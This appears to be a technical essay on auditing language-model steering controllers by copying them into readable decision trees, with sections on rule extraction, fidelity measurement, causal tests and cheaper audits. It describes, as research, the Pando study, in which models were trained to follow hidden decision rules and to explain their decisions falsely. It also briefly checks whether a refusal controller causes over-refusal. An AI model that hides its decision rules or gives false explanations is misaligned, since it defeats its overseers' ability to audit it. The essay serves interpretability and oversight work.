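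Let $k$ be an SAE feature at an earlier token and $q$ one at the current token, with directions $d_k$ and $d_q$. Two numbers, both computed from the model's weights, describe how the pair affects an output feature $u$:

$$\text{attention} = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k, \qquad \text{value} = d_k^\top W_V^\top u$$

The first measures how strongly $q$ makes the current token attend to the earlier one. The second measures how much $k$ then raises or lowers $u$. If both are positive, the pair gives a rule such as "the feature is active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier".

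About 100 such rules describe most of the features well, but the test compared texts where a feature was most active with texts where it was off. A decision tree's threshold would often fall between these extremes, where the rules might do worse.

Some rules describe what must be absent for a feature to respond strongly. One feature responds to web addresses, but much less if "twitter" appeared earlier in the text. Friedman and colleagues found rules like this for more than a quarter of features, and point out that people reading example texts would tend to miss them. The Twitter exception would affect any tree that tests this feature, but an auditor reading the tree wouldn't see it. The auditor could extract rules for only the few features that the finished tree tests, which is much less work than extracting them for the whole dictionary.

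The rules fit worse in later layers of GPT-2, which counts against using them for CRL's HarmBench and GSM8K controllers, at layers 21 and 20 of 26. Simple rules may fit better for the BBQ controller, at layer 5. The method also covers only attention, but features in the residual stream depend on the transformer's other layers too.

### How many levers the tree has to name

Each leaf of the tree names one lever, so the number of levers that a controller uses limits how small its copy can be. Cho and colleagues report how varied CRL's choices are as an entropy,

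$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of choices that go to lever $i$. With natural logarithms, $e^H$ is the effective number of levers, meaning the number that would give the same entropy if the controller used them all equally often. Four equally used levers have an entropy of 1.386, and $e^{1.386} = 4$.

| Task | Entropy | Effective number of levers | Longest reply in tokens |
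|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 2.938 | 19 | 32 |
| XSTest | 4.757 | 116 | 32 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.476 | 239 | 1 |
| GSM8K | 6.695 | 808 | 1,024 |

Cho and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithm. If it were 2, the numbers for HarmBench and GSM8K would be about 8 and 104.

The true number of levers is at least as large as the effective number and can be much larger. A controller that uses one lever 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each has 11 levers but an effective number of 1.7. The rare levers may be the ones an auditor most wants to know about. A lever can also need several leaves if the controller uses it in several unrelated situations.

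For GSM8K, a readable tree can't come close to the original. Suppose the auditor allows 100 leaves. If the controller used 808 levers equally often, the tree could match at most 12% of its choices. Real use is presumably less even, which helps, but only up to a point. Let $p$ be the share of choices that go to the 100 most common levers. The entropy can't exceed the value it would have if use were even within those 100 and even within the other 16,284:

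$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + p \ln 100 + (1-p)\ln 16{,}284$$

With $H = 6.695$, this gives $p \le 0.71$, so the tree would choose the wrong lever on at least 29% of tokens.

A readable tree with a few dozen leaves could copy the HarmBench controller. But a copy is less useful for this controller than for the others, because always amplifying the most active feature works nearly as well. Cho and colleagues also treat unexpectedly low entropy as a possible sign that the SAE lacks the features a task needs, so a controller can be easy to copy because it has few useful features to choose from.

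BBQ looks like the best place to start. The network clearly beats the simple rules on BBQ's ambiguous questions, and it makes only one choice per question, so a copy can't drift. The auditor would first have to calculate the entropy from the intervention log, because making one choice per question doesn't guarantee that the network uses few features. MMLU-Pro answers are also one token long, yet the effective number of features there is 239.

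FSRL is a poor candidate for this kind of tree on any task, because it adjusts dozens of features per token and each leaf specifies only one.

### When a tree is easy to find

Even if a small decision tree that copies the network exists, finding it can be hard. Boix-Adserà (2024) proves in *Towards a theory of model distillation* that an algorithm can extract the tree efficiently if the network represents the tree's intermediate steps linearly.

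An intermediate step is a path from the top of the tree to some point inside it, such as "medicines is active and doubt is not". Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector of all the network's internal activations on input $x$. The assumption is that each path $S$ has a vector $w_S$, of length at most $\tau$, with

$$w_S \cdot \phi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ follows the path} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

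The algorithm starts with single conditions and tests whether a linear formula can compute each one from $\phi(x)$. It discards those that fail, extends the rest by one more condition, and tests again. It then assembles the surviving paths into the tree that best matches the network. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but for arbitrary inputs it also grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth. If the algorithm could use only the network's outputs, not its internal activations, the problem would be NP-hard, so probably no efficient method would solve it in every case.

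Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks that had learned random trees with 100 yes-or-no inputs. For trees of depth 5, the copies matched the original trees on 97 to 100% of inputs. The search used about 539,000 linear tests, 0.02% of the number an exhaustive search would need.

The number of inputs is a practical obstacle for CRL. With 16,384 features, each either active or not, the first round takes 32,768 tests. If the algorithm keeps the best 200 candidates, every further round takes about 6.5 million. A shortlist of 300 features would cut that to about 120,000.

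A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the network computes a small tree. The networks in the experiments had learned from such a tree, but CRL's network learned from rewards, and nothing in its training favours trees. If its choices don't follow a small tree, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good copy.

The linear tests could still help an auditor decide which combinations to include. If a linear formula can detect "medicines without doubt" from CRL's hidden layer but not from its input, the network may have learned to compute that combination. The auditor should run the same test on an untrained network of the same size, because random hidden units also make some combinations easier to detect.

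### Collecting the states

The auditor should collect states from runs steered by the readable tree as well as runs steered by the original controller, as in VIPER, so that the tree also learns from the text its own choices produce. With 1,000 prompts and replies of 32 tokens, each round yields up to 32,000 states, and the original controller labels each one in one pass. The prompts should include unusual topics, because the tree can't learn about a trigger that never occurs in its data.

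Each state's label should be the lever that CRL ranks first, because CRL uses that lever after training. Dmitruka and Freivalds instead sampled three actions per state from their network's probabilities, so the same state could have contradictory labels. They suspect this is why their random forest agreed with the network less often than their single tree did.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a way to grow the tree that would suit an audit. The tree copies a language model that acts as a supervisor. Its thresholds are fixed in advance, so each learned rule reads like one a person wrote. Rules start short, and the method adds a test only when the supervisor's decision contradicts a rule. A rule is trusted once the supervisor has confirmed it in more than one episode, and until then the supervisor makes the decision. An auditor could report the untrusted leaves separately, so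 readers know where the tree's output is a guess.

### Measuring agreement for each lever

A readable copy can have a high overall fidelity score and still fail completely on a rare lever. In this invented example, the tree agrees with the controller on 9,605 of 10,000 tokens.

| Lever | Controller chose it | Tree chose it | Both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusal phrases | 9,000 | 9,200 | 8,900 |
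| legal terms | 900 | 790 | 700 |
| expressions of doubt | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The tree matches the controller 96% of the time overall, but it identifies only 5 of the 100 tokens on which the controller amplifies doubt, so it can't be used to learn when the controller does this.

Random sampling gives strong evidence about common choices and almost none about rare ones. Suppose the tree makes no mistakes on $n$ independently drawn states. The auditor can then say, with confidence $1-\delta$, that it disagrees with the controller on less than a share $\varepsilon$ of such states if

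$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 95% confidence that the share is below 0.1%, $n$ must be about 3,000. The tokens of one reply aren't independent, so the auditor should draw one token from each of 3,000 replies. If the controller uses a lever on only one token in 10,000, this sample will probably contain no cases of it. The auditor therefore needs a separate sample for each lever, drawn from tokens where either the controller or the tree chose it.

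Some disagreements between the tree and the original controller matter much more than others, and for CRL the auditor can measure how much each one changes the reward. At a token where the two disagree, the auditor applies the tree's choice once, lets the original controller steer the rest of the reply, and compares the resulting reward with that of the original reply. If the language model always writes its most likely token, a single rerun gives the exact difference.

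The order of choices can matter too. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree kept the pole up by rapidly switching the direction of its push, while the network made small, smooth corrections. An auditor should check whether the readable copy of a steering controller switches levers about as often as the controller does.

### Testing each rule on the original

Suppose the finished tree contains the rule "amplify 'expressions of doubt' when 'names of medicines' is above 1.0". To test whether this rule also holds for the controller, the auditor takes 200 activations on which the rule applied and the controller amplified doubt. For each one, the auditor sets the medicines feature to zero in the controller's input, leaves the language model unchanged, and records the controller's new choice.

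If 170 of the 200 choices change, the rule looks right, but any large edit might change some choices. The auditor should therefore also make equally large changes along unrelated features. If those change only 12 choices, the medicines feature is probably responsible. The auditor can then raise that feature from zero in small steps to check whether the controller switches near 1.0.

Such an edit may produce an activation that never occurs in real text, and it shifts any feature whose direction overlaps with the medicines feature. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with edited prompts, for example by replacing the medicines with foods. Edited prompts give natural activations but change many features at once. A rule that passes both tests is much safer to rely on than one that passes only one.

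An older study of ordinary prediction models shows why the tree's omissions need testing as well. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, copied ten models that predict students' grades into decision trees. Gender appeared in seven of the trees. The average predictions for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points out of 20 in the models behind those seven trees, and by 0.11 to 0.32 points in the other three models. The small trees left gender out when its effect was weak, so a missing feature doesn't prove that the original model ignores it. An auditor who cares about a particular feature should test it on the controller whether or not it appears in the tree.

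The trees also showed where gender mattered most. In one model, a branch covering 39% of the students accounted for 67% of the total difference. An auditor of a steering controller could use a branch like this to decide which prompts to examine first.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to run these tests instead of just looking at which features are active when the controller moves a lever. The researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, the language model that CRL steers, to follow hidden decision trees. A typical task was deciding whether to buy a car, given ten named facts about it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

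Gradient methods, which measure how sensitive a decision is to each part of the input, raised the auditor's accuracy by 3 to 5 points when the models explained their decisions falsely or not at all. SAE features gave no reliable benefit, even though the tool selected them by gradient. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the other tools' outputs mainly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which facts determined the decision.

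A steering controller is easier to audit in one respect, because it is a small separate network that the auditor can query millions of times instead of ten. But the SAE features would raise the same problem, since many are active at any moment and the controller may use only a few.

AI agents could do some of the auditing, but Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own experimental results. An auditor could let an agent propose features and edited prompts, but should decide beforehand which results would confirm a rule.

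### Cheaper audits

Several simpler audits need no copy at all. The costs below assume 1,000 prompts, and ten rounds of data collection for the tree.

| Audit | Replies to generate | What the auditor could assert | What the auditor could not assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare steered and unsteered replies | 2,000 | how steering changed these replies | why it did, or what it would do on other kinds of prompt |
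| Replace the controller with a fixed rule | 1,000 per rule | whether the score depends on the network | that the network follows the rule |
| Disable a group of levers | 1,000 per group | whether the score depends on that group | when or why the controller uses it |
| Build and test a readable copy | 10,000, plus the tests of each rule | when the controller uses certain levers | what the steered model will write |

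Comparing replies is the most direct way to find harm, and can reveal side effects outside the task a controller was trained for. When Cho and colleagues applied the HarmBench controller to XSTest, the model scored 86.35, the same as the unsteered score in their main results. Training the controller to produce refusals therefore doesn't seem to have made the model refuse more harmless requests on that test. The comparison doesn't establish whether the same holds for other kinds of harmless requests.

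The most useful replacement rule may be to replay the log from another prompt. The auditor records which levers the controller moved on one prompt, then moves the same levers in the same order on a different prompt. This preserves which levers the controller tends to move, but the moves are no longer chosen in response to the text. If the average score stays the same, responding to context does not improve the controller's average score on this test, and a tree that explains when it moves each lever would be of little use.

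A replacement can also correct a misleading impression from the log. FSRL's strongest pushes looked almost fixed in the log, but its smaller, changing pushes must matter to the training loss, because the best fixed vector that Ferrao and colleagues tried had about twice the loss.

Ferrao and colleagues discovered FSRL's reliance on style by disabling levers in groups. With CRL, the auditor must choose between two versions of this test. The first cancels any forbidden push, which shows how much that push contributed. The second lets the controller take its next choice instead, which shows how well the controller performs without the group. If the score falls in the first version but not in the second, the controller has good substitutes for those levers.

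None of these audits shows when the controller uses a lever, which is the main reason to build a tree. The tree doesn't add any information to the records it came from, however. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help an ideal auditor who already has a set of recorded decisions:

$$0 \le \text{accuracy with the tool} - \text{accuracy without it} \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond what the records and the new input already give. For a tree fitted only to those records, $I$ is zero. Such a tree may still help a real auditor, who can't make sense of 320,000 recorded choices but may well be able to read 30 rules.

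After the tests, the auditor could claim, for example, "On prompts like these, the controller amplifies doubt mainly when the text mentions medicines. Removing that feature changed its choice in 170 of 200 cases, and the tree finds 90% of the tokens where it amplifies doubt." This claim covers only the amplification of doubt on one kind of prompt. It leaves open what the controller does on the other 10% of those tokens and whether amplifying doubt improves the answers.
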